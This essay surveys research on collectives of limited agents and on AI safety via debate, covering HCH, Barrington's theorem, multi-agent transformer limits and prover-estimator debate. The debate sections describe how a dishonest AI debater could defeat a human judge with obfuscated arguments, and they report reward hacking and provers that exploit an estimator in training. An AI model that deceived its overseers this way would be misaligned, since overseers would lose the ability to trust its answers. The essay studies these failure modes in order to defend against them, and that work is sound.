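Wentworth accepted that some work divides well, and gave production lines and competitive markets as examples. But he argued that a plan for aligning AI by decomposition needs nearly everything to divide well, because the members must split the problem, then split each part, and so on. One part that nobody can split may be enough to ruin the result. If a problem has 200 essential parts and each has a 99% chance of being divisible, the chance that all of them are is only 13%. The calculation assumes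 that there is no way around a difficult part, which is often false, but it explains why these examples didn't reassure him.

Several replies discussed what could be learned from the relay. Ought's researchers had already said that players might improve with practice. Before anybody played, Rohin Shah, who had summarised Christiano's posts on universality, had written that he expected the relay to need more than 250 hours, or 1,500 turns, for one hard problem, if it succeeded at all. For a 45-minute problem, he thought it plausible that the fifth person would ignore the first four and simply solve it. He would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even on somewhat harder problems.

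The relay's result is only weak evidence for Wentworth's view that decomposition is hopeless, because Shah, who was hopeful about it, also expected that result. It does count against anyone who thought ten-minute turns would work without preparation. Ought didn't continue the relay to test Shah's optimism about longer turns.

Wentworth made the argument about companies sound more one-sided than it was. One commenter pointed out that groups regularly do things individuals can't, and that nearly all start-ups that sell for more than $100 million have over 100 employees. Wentworth answered that 100 people of course get more done in a month than one person, because they work 100 times as many hours. He also suspected that success leads to hiring more than the reverse, and cited Instagram, which had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion.

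A programmer in the same discussion guessed from his own projects that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so 100 people do the work of ten. That is a poor return on wages, but it could be acceptable for a tree of cheap copies if the only aim were to get more done. The tree would still not help with a problem that requires one person to know everything relevant, and an engineer who had worked on many small teams thought design problems were often like that. In his experience, ten people can design something better than any of them could alone, but only if they constantly explain things to one another until they all understand most of the project. For example, the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change an algorithm. He was sure that the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with 100 who each had a tenth of the time.

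Successful companies are weak evidence for HCH, since their employees remember the work for years. Wei Dai, who had won a prize from Christiano for criticizing the same plan, objected that failing companies are also weak evidence against it if they fail because employees want different things. Economists' explanations of inefficiency in firms and markets mostly assume that people have conflicting interests, and he noted that copies of one person wouldn't. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who basically shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

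Another participant in the discussion gave an example from a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted one another completely, but spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and the arguments mostly stopped. The difficulty had been in working out how much a visit to a friend was worth to one person and how much it harmed the others, not in anyone cheating. The price gave them that information, as the price of tin did in Hayek's example. Dai accepted that coordination takes effort even without conflict, but thought a tree with an enormous supply of free labour might be able to manage it.

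Wentworth found Shah's point about preparation the most convincing reply. Teaching an elaborate way of working to 10,000 employees takes 10,000 times as much effort as teaching it to one. If the members are copies of one AI model, somebody has to develop the method only once. A collective of copies could therefore use much more careful rules for questions, notes and checks than would be practical in any human office. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if the case for HCH rested on it, researchers should say so in their proposals and make testing such rules on people a high priority.

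The relay hadn't done that, because its players made up their rules as they went. In September 2022 Ought released a programming library and a tutorial for writing such rules for language models rather than people.

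## What has been proved about collectives of limited agents, 1989 to 2025

The players in Ought's relay could write as much as they liked, and some spent a whole turn reading. Computer scientists have studied the opposite extreme, in which members follow their rules perfectly but can pass on almost nothing. In the simplest version, the members stand in a line. Each sees one bit of the input, a 0 or a 1, along with the previous member's note, writes a new note, and is finished.

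Suppose each bit is a vote, with 1 for yes. The *parity* of the bits is whether the number of yes votes is odd or even, and the note needs only two possible values to track it, "even so far" and "odd so far". A member who sees a 0 copies the note, and a member who sees a 1 switches it to the other value. A million members can find the parity this way without any of them learning how many people voted yes. Two values are also enough to find out whether the vote was unanimous.

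A majority vote is harder. Suppose that 101 people vote and the note has passed through the first 50. The note needs a different value for each possible total of yes votes from 0 to 50, because any difference in the total could decide the result. For example, 31 more yes votes would turn a total of 20 into a majority, but not a total of 19. So the note needs at least 51 possible values at that point, and more for a larger electorate.

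### Counting with five values

The relay can do more if new members may look at the same bits again. Computer scientists call such a relay a branching program. Its *width* is the number of values that a note can have, and its *length* is the number of turns. Viola and Zhou (2009) mention in *Barrington's Theorem* that three values are enough for any function if the length can grow exponentially. The relay can check the votes against every possible combination of votes, but 101 votes have more than $10^{30}$ combinations. In 1983 Allan Borodin and colleagues conjectured that no fixed number of values would allow a much shorter relay for majority.

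In *Bounded Width Branching Programs* (1986), David Barrington, then a doctoral student at MIT, imagined a chimpanzee that looks at black and white squares one at a time through a window. It can remember one symbol from a small vocabulary and follow a long list of simple instructions. The chimpanzee can't count, so it seems plausible that no list of reasonable length would let it find out whether most of the squares are black. Barrington had set out to prove results of this kind, but he proved instead that five symbols are enough, and that the length of the list grows only as a power of the number of squares. The journal version of the proof appeared in 1989.

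His members use rules that rearrange the five values. The rule written (1 2 3 4 5) turns 1 into 2, 2 into 3, 3 into 4, 4 into 5, and 5 back into 1. It is called a *five-cycle* because it moves all five values round in a single loop. Another five-cycle, (1 3 5 4 2), turns 1 into 3, 3 into 5, 5 into 4, 4 into 2, and 2 back into 1.

Four members can use these rules to find out whether two bits, $x$ and $y$, are both 1. The first and third members see $x$, and the second and fourth see $y$. A member who sees a 0 copies the note. A member who sees a 1 changes it as follows:

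| Note received | First member, (1 2 3 4 5) | Second member, (1 3 5 4 2) | Third member, undoing (1 2 3 4 5) | Fourth member, undoing (1 3 5 4 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The note starts as 1. If both bits are 1, the four members change it to 2, then 1, then 5, then 3. If only $x$ is 1, the first member changes it to 2 and the third changes it back to 1. If only $y$ is 1, the second member changes it to 3 and the fourth changes it back to 1. If both are 0, no member changes it. So the final note is 3 if both bits are 1, and 1 otherwise.

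The same thing happens with a Rubik's Cube. If you turn the right face, turn the top face, then turn the right face back and the top face back, in that order, the cube ends up scrambled. If you leave out both turns of the top face, the cube ends up as it started.

Two values would have been enough for this small task, but Barrington's version lets a larger relay use the whole group wherever it would have used one member. Whatever the starting note, the four members together either leave it unchanged or apply one fixed five-cycle, which *NC1 and Barrington's Theorem* (Barrington, 2019) gives as (1 3 2 5 4). The group therefore behaves like a single member whose bit is 1 exactly when $x$ and $y$ are both 1.

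Two adjustments make this work for any formula. Any five-cycle can replace any other if the first member renames the five values and the last member restores the names. To turn a yes into a no, the last member also undoes the five-cycle, so the note comes back unchanged when the answer is yes and changed when it is no. Neither adjustment adds a turn. "And" and "not" are enough to express "or", since "$x$ or $y$" means that $x$ and $y$ are not both 0.

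Each layer of "and" or "or" multiplies the length by at most four, because the relay has to do and undo both parts. A circuit with $d$ layers therefore gives a relay with

$$\text{length}\leq 4^d.$$

NC¹ is the class of functions of $n$ bits that circuits can compute with a number of layers proportional to $\log n$, where each "and" or "or" combines two inputs. If a circuit has $d=c\log_2 n$ layers, then $4^d=n^{2c}$, which is a fixed power of $n$. Majority and the multiplication of whole numbers both belong to NC¹. Barrington proved that relays with a fixed number of values and a length bounded by a power of $n$ can compute exactly the functions in NC¹.

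A relay can be too long to run even when its length is bounded by a fixed power of the input size. Checking 1,024 bits for unanimity takes a circuit of ten layers, so Barrington's construction uses 1,048,576 turns and visits each bit 1,024 times, while the plain two-value relay needs only 1,024 turns. The construction in *Subquadratic Simulations of Balanced Formulae by Branching Programs* (Cai and Lipton, 1994) would reduce the million turns to roughly 280,000. For majority, if the circuit has $5\log_2 n$ layers, the bound for 1,000 voters is $10^{30}$ turns, compared with more than $10^{300}$ for testing every outcome, and both are too many to run.

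Five is the smallest number of values for which the trick is known to work. With three, doing and undoing two rearrangements always leaves either no change or a rotation of all three values. Two rotations give the same result in either order, so doing and undoing them changes nothing, and the trick can't be repeated. Barrington showed that three-value relays restricted to rearrangements need exponential length even to check for unanimity. The short two-value relay avoids this restriction because a no vote turns both values into "not unanimous", which is not a rearrangement. The trick also fails with four values, though in 2019 Barrington thought some other method might conceivably succeed.

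Hand-off notes can be very short if later members can go back to the source and know where to look. A relay can count a thousand votes while remembering, as Lance Fortnow put it in a blog post, *Barrington's Theorem* (2008), less than three bits of information. The note doesn't have to contain the votes because later members can still look at them. Pointers to text give later members the same access in strong HCH, as does a complete log kept outside a language model's context window.

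The instructions for Barrington's members specify which bit each of them sees and what to do with it. His proof is also a method for writing these instructions, and he showed that the method takes little computation. But somebody has to supply the circuit it starts from. A member who receives a 4 and passes on a 5 can't tell whether she is helping to count votes or multiply numbers. She is in nearly the same position as the dog in Yudkowsky's critique, which operates a computer without knowing what the computer is computing.

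These relays also require every member to follow its rule exactly. Because each rule only rearranges the values, two different notes always stay different, so a single mistake always makes the final note wrong. If members make a mistake once in a million turns on average, the relay of 1,048,576 turns has a 65% chance of containing at least one.

### What HCH could compute in principle

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, worked out how powerful HCH would be if its members could follow any efficient procedure. He sorted yes-or-no problems by the work they require. P contains the problems that some program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input's length, $n$. EXP allows up to $2^{p(n)}$ steps, where $p(n)$ is such a power. R contains every problem for which some program always stops with the right answer, however long that takes. Some problems, such as deciding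 whether any given program will ever stop, are outside R.

Hubinger represented the human by a program that can solve every problem in P and nothing harder. The human can ask a model $M$ for help, and the training rewards $M$ for answering as she would. A perfectly trained model therefore satisfies

$$M(Q)=H(Q;M)$$

for every question $Q$, where $H(Q;M)$ is the answer she gives with $M$'s help. A training method *accesses* a class if, for every problem in it, she has some strategy that guarantees that every perfectly trained model answers correctly. Simply imitating her without amplification accesses P. Hubinger proved that weak HCH accesses at least EXP and that strong HCH, with pointers, accesses R.

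The proof for weak HCH can be simplified a little by imagining a computer as a row of cells, one of which has a marker showing where the computer is working. What a cell contains after a step depends only on what it and its two neighbours contained before. If $c(t,j)$ is the content of cell $j$ after $t$ steps, then

$$c(t,j)=F\big(c(t-1,j-1),\,c(t-1,j),\,c(t-1,j+1)\big),$$

where $F$ is a fixed table of rules. A member who has to say what is in cell 7 after 1,000 steps asks what was in cells 6, 7 and 8 after 999 steps, then looks up the result. The members she asks do the same, and those who get a question about step 0 read the answer from the original input.

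If the answers for one step are right, so are the answers for the next, so the final answer is right too. Every question is short, because even $2^{100}$ has only 31 digits. Each member does very little work, and the human needs to know only the table and the number of steps to ask about.

The question about cell 7 after 1,000 steps leads to only about a million different questions. But members in separate branches of weak HCH can't share answers, so the bottom layer alone has $3^{1000}$ members, a number with 478 digits. A program that takes $2^{100}$ steps needs $2^{100}$ layers.

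Strong HCH does better, essentially because, as Ought argued, a tree with pointers can run any program one step at a time. Questions stay short even if the row grows without limit, and nobody has to know in advance when the program will stop.

The main objection is that Hubinger put no limit on the model's computation. EXP contains problems that no program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of $n$, and a perfectly trained model would have to solve those too, so no company could build it. One reader argued that this also weakens the case for safety, because the arguments that such training is safe are about the perfect model, and any model people build will be imperfect. Hubinger agreed that the arguments don't automatically carry over to imperfect models, and thought the solution was to find guarantees that hold for them too.

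Another reader thought the result was still worth having, just as it is reassuring to know that a learning method would find the best solution with unlimited data and computation. That comparison is fair for finding out whether the tree's structure itself rules anything out, but the result gives no estimate of what a tree with a realistic budget could do.

The idealised human is also unlike real people, because complexity classes such as P describe how work grows with the size of a problem, while people have fixed limits. Adding up a trillion numbers is in P, but nobody can do it by hand, and a person can easily solve a small puzzle of a kind that may lie outside P. This difference matters less for this proof, since a person can easily look up an entry in a table. The source of the table matters much more, because Hubinger's human has a different strategy for each problem, and that strategy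 contains a program that already solves it.

### One job among several language models

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, proved more practical limits. They divided an input of length $N$ equally among $w$ agents, each an idealised version of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. An agent can write a token for itself or send one to others. The *size* of a job is the total number of steps all the agents take, and its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest chain where each step must wait for the one before it. Depth roughly measures how long the job takes.

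Their most general result is that a single agent can replace any such collective while writing at most a constant factor more text than the members write in total. The agent plays each member in turn. On each turn it writes down which member it is playing, then writes what that member would have written, using only what that member would have seen. If ten members write 1,000 tokens each, the single agent writes about 20,000.

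So splitting a job among copies can't reduce the total work by more than that factor. As in Tran and Kiela's proof, though, the single agent must have access to everything, which here means the entire input and every agent's messages.

A collective may still be faster, by an amount that depends on the task. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues worked out the speedup for three tasks. The table omits constant factors.

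| Task | Size | Depth | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | $w$ | constant | constant |
| State tracking | $N$ | $N/w+\log w$ | $w$ |
| $k$-hop reasoning | at most $wk$ | $k$ | $k$ |

Recall means finding one stored item, such as Ada's number in a phone book divided among ten agents. All ten look for her name, and the one who finds it reports the number. This takes hardly any communication, but it is no faster than using one agent, because an idealised transformer can find a name in a long list in a single step. The collective is useful only if the phone book is too long for one agent.

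State tracking means following something through a series of changes. The simplest case is parity, which is whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of 1s. Suppose four agents hold the bits 11, 10, 01 and 00, so their pieces are even, odd, odd and even. The first agent reports to the second, which finds that the first half is odd. The third reports to the fourth, which finds that the second half is odd too. Combining the two odd halves gives an even total. With 1,024 bits, one agent takes about 1,024 sequential steps, while 32 agents need about 32 steps for their own pieces and five rounds of reports. With 1,024 agents, the total falls to about 11 steps, though the number of messages grows with the number of agents.

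The same method works for Barrington's long relay. Each member can report the rearrangement that her rule and her bit produce, without waiting for a note. Neighbours combine their rearrangements in pairs, then the pairs combine theirs, and so on, which reduces 1,048,576 turns to 20 rounds. The reports are longer, because each must specify one of the 120 ways to rearrange five values.

In $k$-hop reasoning, each step depends on a fact that the previous step identified. Suppose the question is "Who is the friend of Bea's boss?" One agent knows that Bea's boss is Carl, and another knows that Carl's friend is Dee. The second agent can't tell that its fact matters until somebody mentions Carl. So a manager asks all the agents for Bea's boss, waits for the answer, and then asks them for Carl's friend. A question with 20 such steps needs about 20 rounds, however many agents search their facts in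 each round.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used rearrangements of five items again to show that the messages are unavoidable. Suppose two agents have to work out the combined effect of 1,000 rearrangements. If each has 500 in a row, one can combine its own and send the other the result in a single short message. If one has the odd-numbered rearrangements and the other has the even-numbered ones, the number of messages has to grow in proportion to the number of rearrangements. The task and the agents are the same in both cases, so whoever decides what each agent sees can make a task easy or hard to divide.

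A majority vote among independent agents can correct occasional mistakes, but it is a poor substitute for this kind of cooperation when the calculation is too long for any one agent. Suppose that each agent sees all $N$ bits but can take only about $\log N$ steps, and a majority vote decides the parity. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues proved that the vote then needs at least $2^{\Omega(N^c)}$ agents for some constant $c>0$, a number that grows faster than any fixed power of $N$. If the agents instead divide up the bits and combine their reports, $N$ agents can find the parity in about $\log N$ steps.

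### Trying the protocols on real models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested these methods on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They fixed in advance which agents would communicate with each other and instructed each agent how to do its part. For comparison, eight copies of the model each worked on the whole input and then voted.

The recall task was to find a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, hidden in a long collection of essays. The voters found it less reliably as the text got longer, while agents that each read a short piece did about equally well at every length. On the parity of strings of 16 to 512 bits, combining reports in stages was the most accurate method, and its lead grew with the length of the string. On questions with 4 to 20 hops, asking one hop at a time usually did better than voting, especially on questions with more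 hops. Voting sometimes did better on four-hop questions, probably because each extra round gave the collective another chance to make a mistake.

The proof that one agent can replace many is about ideal transformers, so these experiments don't contradict it. The gain came from giving each real model a piece it could handle reliably. The comparison favoured the collectives somewhat, because the researchers tuned the size of the pieces for accuracy and used many more agents on long inputs. On 512-bit inputs, for example, one collective had a manager and 64 workers with eight bits each, and it was compared with eight voters. The researchers didn't test models trained to reason at length, because such models tend to ignore instructions about which method to use.

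Errors can also spoil a good protocol. If every call to a model in the parity task independently goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and there are $M$ calls, the final answer is wrong with probability

$$\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^M}{2}.$$

Two mistakes cancel out, so the final answer is wrong only if the number of mistakes is odd. Agents that combine 1,024 bits in pairs make 1,023 calls. If one call in a thousand goes wrong, the final answer is wrong 44% of the time, which is little better than guessing. Combining four bits at a time takes 341 calls. If the model's error rate per call is no higher with four bits than with two, the final answer is then wrong 25% of the time.

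### Finding the program

All of these collectives start work after somebody else has found the method. Barrington's members receive rules made from a circuit, Hubinger's human has a program for the problem, and the Llama models had instructions for counting ones. Given a method, small memories, short lives and narrow views limit what a collective can do much less than one might expect, if there are enough members and they make few enough mistakes. These theorems therefore answer the doubt that short-lived members could carry out a long calculation, though Yudkowsky had never denied that they could.

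A program that is easy to run may have been hard to find. One reader of Hubinger's proofs pointed out that printing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is in P, since a program can contain the proof and print it. A relay could print it too, if each member's instructions gave her one letter to write, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to find a proof.

A large enough tree could search exhaustively instead of waiting for them. A computer can check a formal proof one step at a time, so the members could go through every text of up to 1,000 characters and keep the first valid proof of a theorem they cared about. They could also try every short program for training a neural network, eventually reaching Hessian-free optimisation. In this sense, Christiano is right that it is hard to name something the collective could never do.

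With 100 different characters, though, there are $10^{2000}$ texts of that length. The search for a training method would also be the kind Christiano wanted to avoid, but it counts in the theorems as computation like any other. The theorems give no upper limit on the number of members needed to reach the same idea through steps whose purpose the members could judge.

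## Arguments whose every step looks sound, 2018 to 2026

When a collective reaches an answer through a million steps, nobody can read them all, but somebody still has to decide whether to trust the answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), published the same year as Yudkowsky's critique, that two AI systems argue about the answer while a human judges. The human looks at only a tiny part of the reasoning, which the debaters choose.

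### One path through the tree

Each debater first states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks whoever said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

One of the paper's examples is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. All the possible points and replies form an enormous tree, but the debate follows only one path down it. If both debaters play well, that path leads to the point that decides the answer. Christiano's tree of 1,111,111 people has six levels below the root, so a debate about it would visit only seven people.

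Prime numbers show why checking one path can be enough. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. She also has to say how many are in each half. If she correctly says 15 for the numbers up to 50, she has to say 11 for the rest, which is one too many. Bob picks the half with the lie, Alice splits it again, and so on. After seven splits she may be defending the claim that 99 is prime, which the judge can refute by dividing by 3. The judge has to add two counts at each split and test one number, but never has to count the primes.

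Irving and colleagues made the general claim precise by replacing the human with an efficient program $H$. Alice can win a debate about a question $q$ if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)=1.$$

In words, she has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until $H$ accepts. If the number of statements can grow as a power of the question's length, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with memory bounded by a power of the input's length, however long it runs. A judge without debaters can settle only problems in P, and a judge who receives a proof from one debater can settle those in NP, the problems whose answers are easy to check.

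*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) later showed how little the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob then names one step that he says is wrong. If there are about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it.

For a collective, this would mean that local checks can verify a whole that no judge sees. But Bob has to know where the lie is. He can count the primes up to 100 himself. For all numbers of up to 300 binary digits, the debate needs only about 300 splits, but the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around $10^{45}$ steps. Both theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. For real debaters, the proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues called an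 empirical claim.

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) reports an experiment on an easy case. A small neural network, acting as the judge, was trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% when the lying debater had to name its digit in advance, and to 74.4% when it could change its answer. So a judge who sees almost nothing can benefit from a debate when the honest debater can find the pixels that matter and neither debater can fake one.

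### An error that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano then tried the game with people. Debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who didn't know enough physics to solve them. To qualify, judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easier physics question wrong.

At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or changing what their words meant. The researchers fixed much of this with stricter rules. One let a debater cross-examine an opponent's teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement, and so didn't know which meaning had since become convenient. But in *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a trick they couldn't prevent. A dishonest debater can build an argument containing a fatal error that neither debater can locate. They called this an obfuscated argument.

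Suppose both debaters know from long experience that a certain dam is unsafe, but Alice has to argue that it is safe. She picks a relevant statement that neither of them can settle, such as "the rock under the dam is granite", and makes two claims:

1. The rock is granite.
2. If the rock is granite, the dam is safe.

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If the rock is granite, claim 2 is false, and otherwise claim 1 is false. Exactly one claim is false, and to both debaters the odds look even. Alice can now defend each claim with two more, using a new unsettled statement each time. For example, if $A$ is the claim about granite and $B$ is the new statement, she can replace $A$ with

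$$B\Rightarrow A \qquad\text{and}\qquad (B\Rightarrow A)\Rightarrow A.$$

If $A$ is true, both are true. If $A$ is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on $B$. After ten rounds Alice has 1,024 claims. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

Call it 1,000 steps. A judge who checks ten of them finds the false one with probability

$$\frac{10}{1000}=1\%.$$

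If she initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step, then after checking ten steps and finding no error she should still put the chance of a false step at 49.7%. She would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding the false step, if there is one.

Bob can't help her. He is certain that the dam is unsafe, but he rightly gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true, so he can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps. Checking ten steps of each argument usually won't show which one is flawed, because ten checks miss the mistake in the flawed one 99 times out of 100.

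The judge could tell the two apart if she knew that Bob would have found any mistake. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number that is known to have factors, though nobody has found them. A liar can claim that it has no factor below some number $X$ and none above it. To say which half is wrong, the honest debater would have to make progress on factoring it. They didn't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because an honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof of a primality test is much easier than finding a factor. They saw no such difference in the physics problems. An expert may feel that an approach is making a problem needlessly messy, but she developed that feel over hundreds of problems and can't prove to a layperson in a few steps that she is right.

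Honest arguments were also long. The researchers laid out two for comparison, and less than half of each took about 30 claims. On any single claim, the two sides' probabilities were at most about as far apart as 100% and 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side. Ought's judges of film-review arguments, who also saw one step at a time, were far less reliable than that.

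The researchers reported that they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. This is good evidence that the trick works in ordinary language, but it doesn't show how often a trained model would use it. The researchers also hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors in the transcripts.

Barnes and Christiano argued that if the debaters' computing power is limited, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could support with an argument written out in full. In complexity theory, this reduces the power of debate from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems with a proof short enough for an efficient judge to check using random choices. These problems don't require a debate, because a model trained to imitate the judge could read every step.

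Amplification has the same weakness. According to a reply under the post, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a tree that includes subquestions the model can't answer. One can't always tell such a tree from a good one without expanding all of it. This is also a problem for Christiano's hope for universality, since an overseer made of such a tree might miss information that the model has.

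### Making the liar find the mistake

One response is to limit the work required of the honest side. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs only a number of steps bounded by a power of the problem's size, even if the liar uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a human can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this is often impractical because an AI system may reach an answer by a short route of its own, while the version a human could follow is too long for anyone to write.

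*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single path but switches which debater has to find the mistake. Alice is now the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
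4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. She splits that subclaim, and Bob gives probabilities for the new parts. If these imply a different figure for the subclaim from the one he gave before, Alice gains the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one.
6. They repeat this until the last round, when a human judges the remaining subclaim and the scoring compares Bob's probability with the human's answer.

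Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average the more her answer agrees with Bob's first probability. Bob gets the negative of her score in the later rounds.

Suppose Alice uses the argument about the dam. Bob answers that exactly one of her first two claims is false, with even odds, so he gives each of them 50%. She picks the granite claim and splits it. Bob says there is a 50% chance that both parts are true, a 25% chance that only the first is false and a 25% chance that only the second is. Each part now has a probability of 75%, but the chance that both hold is still 50%, so his figures agree and Alice gains nothing. After ten rounds he gives the last claim a probability of 1,023/1,024. If Alice says that this is too low, her average gain is

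$$\frac{1023}{1024}\cdot\frac{1}{1024}-\frac{1}{1024}\cdot\frac{1023}{1024}=0.$$

Bob has defeated the argument without ever finding the false claim. He only had to be honest about how little he knew.

A dishonest Bob can use the same method against a true argument. If the argument has 1,000 sound steps that all have to hold, he can deny the conclusion while claiming only 0.1% doubt about each step. Alice gains little from picking any one step, because he is almost right about each of them.

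The *stability* condition rules this out. A way of splitting a claim is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong,

$$P(\text{the combined answer is wrong})\leq\rho\,\varepsilon,$$

however the errors coincide. For a chain of 1,000 necessary steps, $\rho$ is 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error at each step is enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong if exactly one step always fails. Now suppose that a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to change the result, so $\rho$ is 66/17, or about 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most about a 4% chance.

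The main theorem has two halves. If Alice knows the right answer to every subclaim and her splits are stable, she can expect a reward of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

whatever Bob does, where $d$ is the number of rounds after the first estimate. And for every strategy that Alice might use, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power than hers who limits her average reward to

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is right})}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta,$$

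where $\eta$ is an error that Bob can make smaller by computing more. So Alice does best by telling the truth. The second half doesn't require stability. If the only arguments available are unstable, the protocol rejects the true ones along with the false ones, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so Alice may still lie successfully on a particular one. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using the true answers, so nobody can run the construction, and training has to find him by other means. Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, one factor alone is $2^{30}$, about a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the paper to correct a definition of stability that had made the main theorem wrong.

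They expect stability to hold where many pieces of uncertain evidence point to the same conclusion, as in empirical science. It fails for most mathematical proofs, where a single gap invalidates the whole proof, and they suggest leaving those to software that checks proofs mechanically. It would also fail for the claim that a program has no security hole, if the argument examines each part of the program once. Many of the collectives best at carrying out long procedures are unstable too. For example, on Prony's sheets, one wrong difference spoiled every number below it.

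### How many checks are unavoidable

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either pick a subclaim for the next round or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

If Bob's opponent says that 66 of 99 papers support her and the overall claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong or not support her. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of catching her. If she claims exactly 50 of 99, a single bad paper would overturn the result, and a random check might find it only one time in 50. Bob can object to that second argument without opening any of the papers. Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one gives a guarantee for each question, and honest play is best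 for each debater whatever the other does.

Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least $1/\rho$ in each round, so over $d$ rounds it is at least $1/\rho^d$, and the debate has to be run about $\rho^d$ times to catch the lie reliably. With 99 papers at each of three levels and $\rho=4$, that is on the order of 64 runs instead of 970,299 checks. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using only the answers to questions and no information about how those answers are related.

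The result is discouraging for the dam argument. Each split has two parts that must both be true, so $\rho=2$, and ten rounds give $2^{10}=1{,}024$, the number of steps in the whole argument. When every step in a chain matters, choosing carefully where to look cannot replace checking nearly all of them. Reading 23 bits of a million-step computation is enough for a judge only if somebody already knows which step is wrong.

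There have been few tests with trained models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models as prover and estimator on questions about long passages, with larger models in place of the human judge. The provers exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed nothing, instead of learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's ideal players and the ones training finds, and they don't think size alone explains it. But their base model has only about a billion parameters, and even before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. They also trained the estimator directly on the larger models' verdicts, which alters the game the theory describes. The result is weak evidence about large models, though it supports the worry that a suitable estimator may exist without training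 ever finding it.

Ordinary debate has done better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes training on mathematics problems with known answers, with a language model as judge. When a single model was trained to score well with the judge, its scores kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. When two models debated, accuracy rose along with the scores. This is encouraging for debate as a training method, but average accuracy can rise even if debaters can still use obfuscated arguments on some questions.

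### Inspecting a collective

A collective of 1,000 honest, competent members who each contribute one necessary step can reach a wrong result because one member is mistaken, even if every member can give a sensible reason for her step. An inspector who interviews ten of them will probably leave satisfied. She will have learned something about the members and their messages, but almost nothing about whether the result is true.

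A collective can do more than a single judge because it can assign another 1,000 members to check the steps, one each. If each checker notices 90% of false steps and wrongly objects to 1% of sound ones, about ten objections will come back whether or not there is a real mistake. Further checkers would sort out most of those ten, provided the checkers don't all make the same mistakes, as the three checks in Christiano's filter might. Checking every step in a tree with a trillion members would take another trillion members.

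As with the 10,000 tram reports, a collective that keeps whichever arguments survive ten spot checks will also keep those whose mistakes are rare or hard to see, even if nobody lies.

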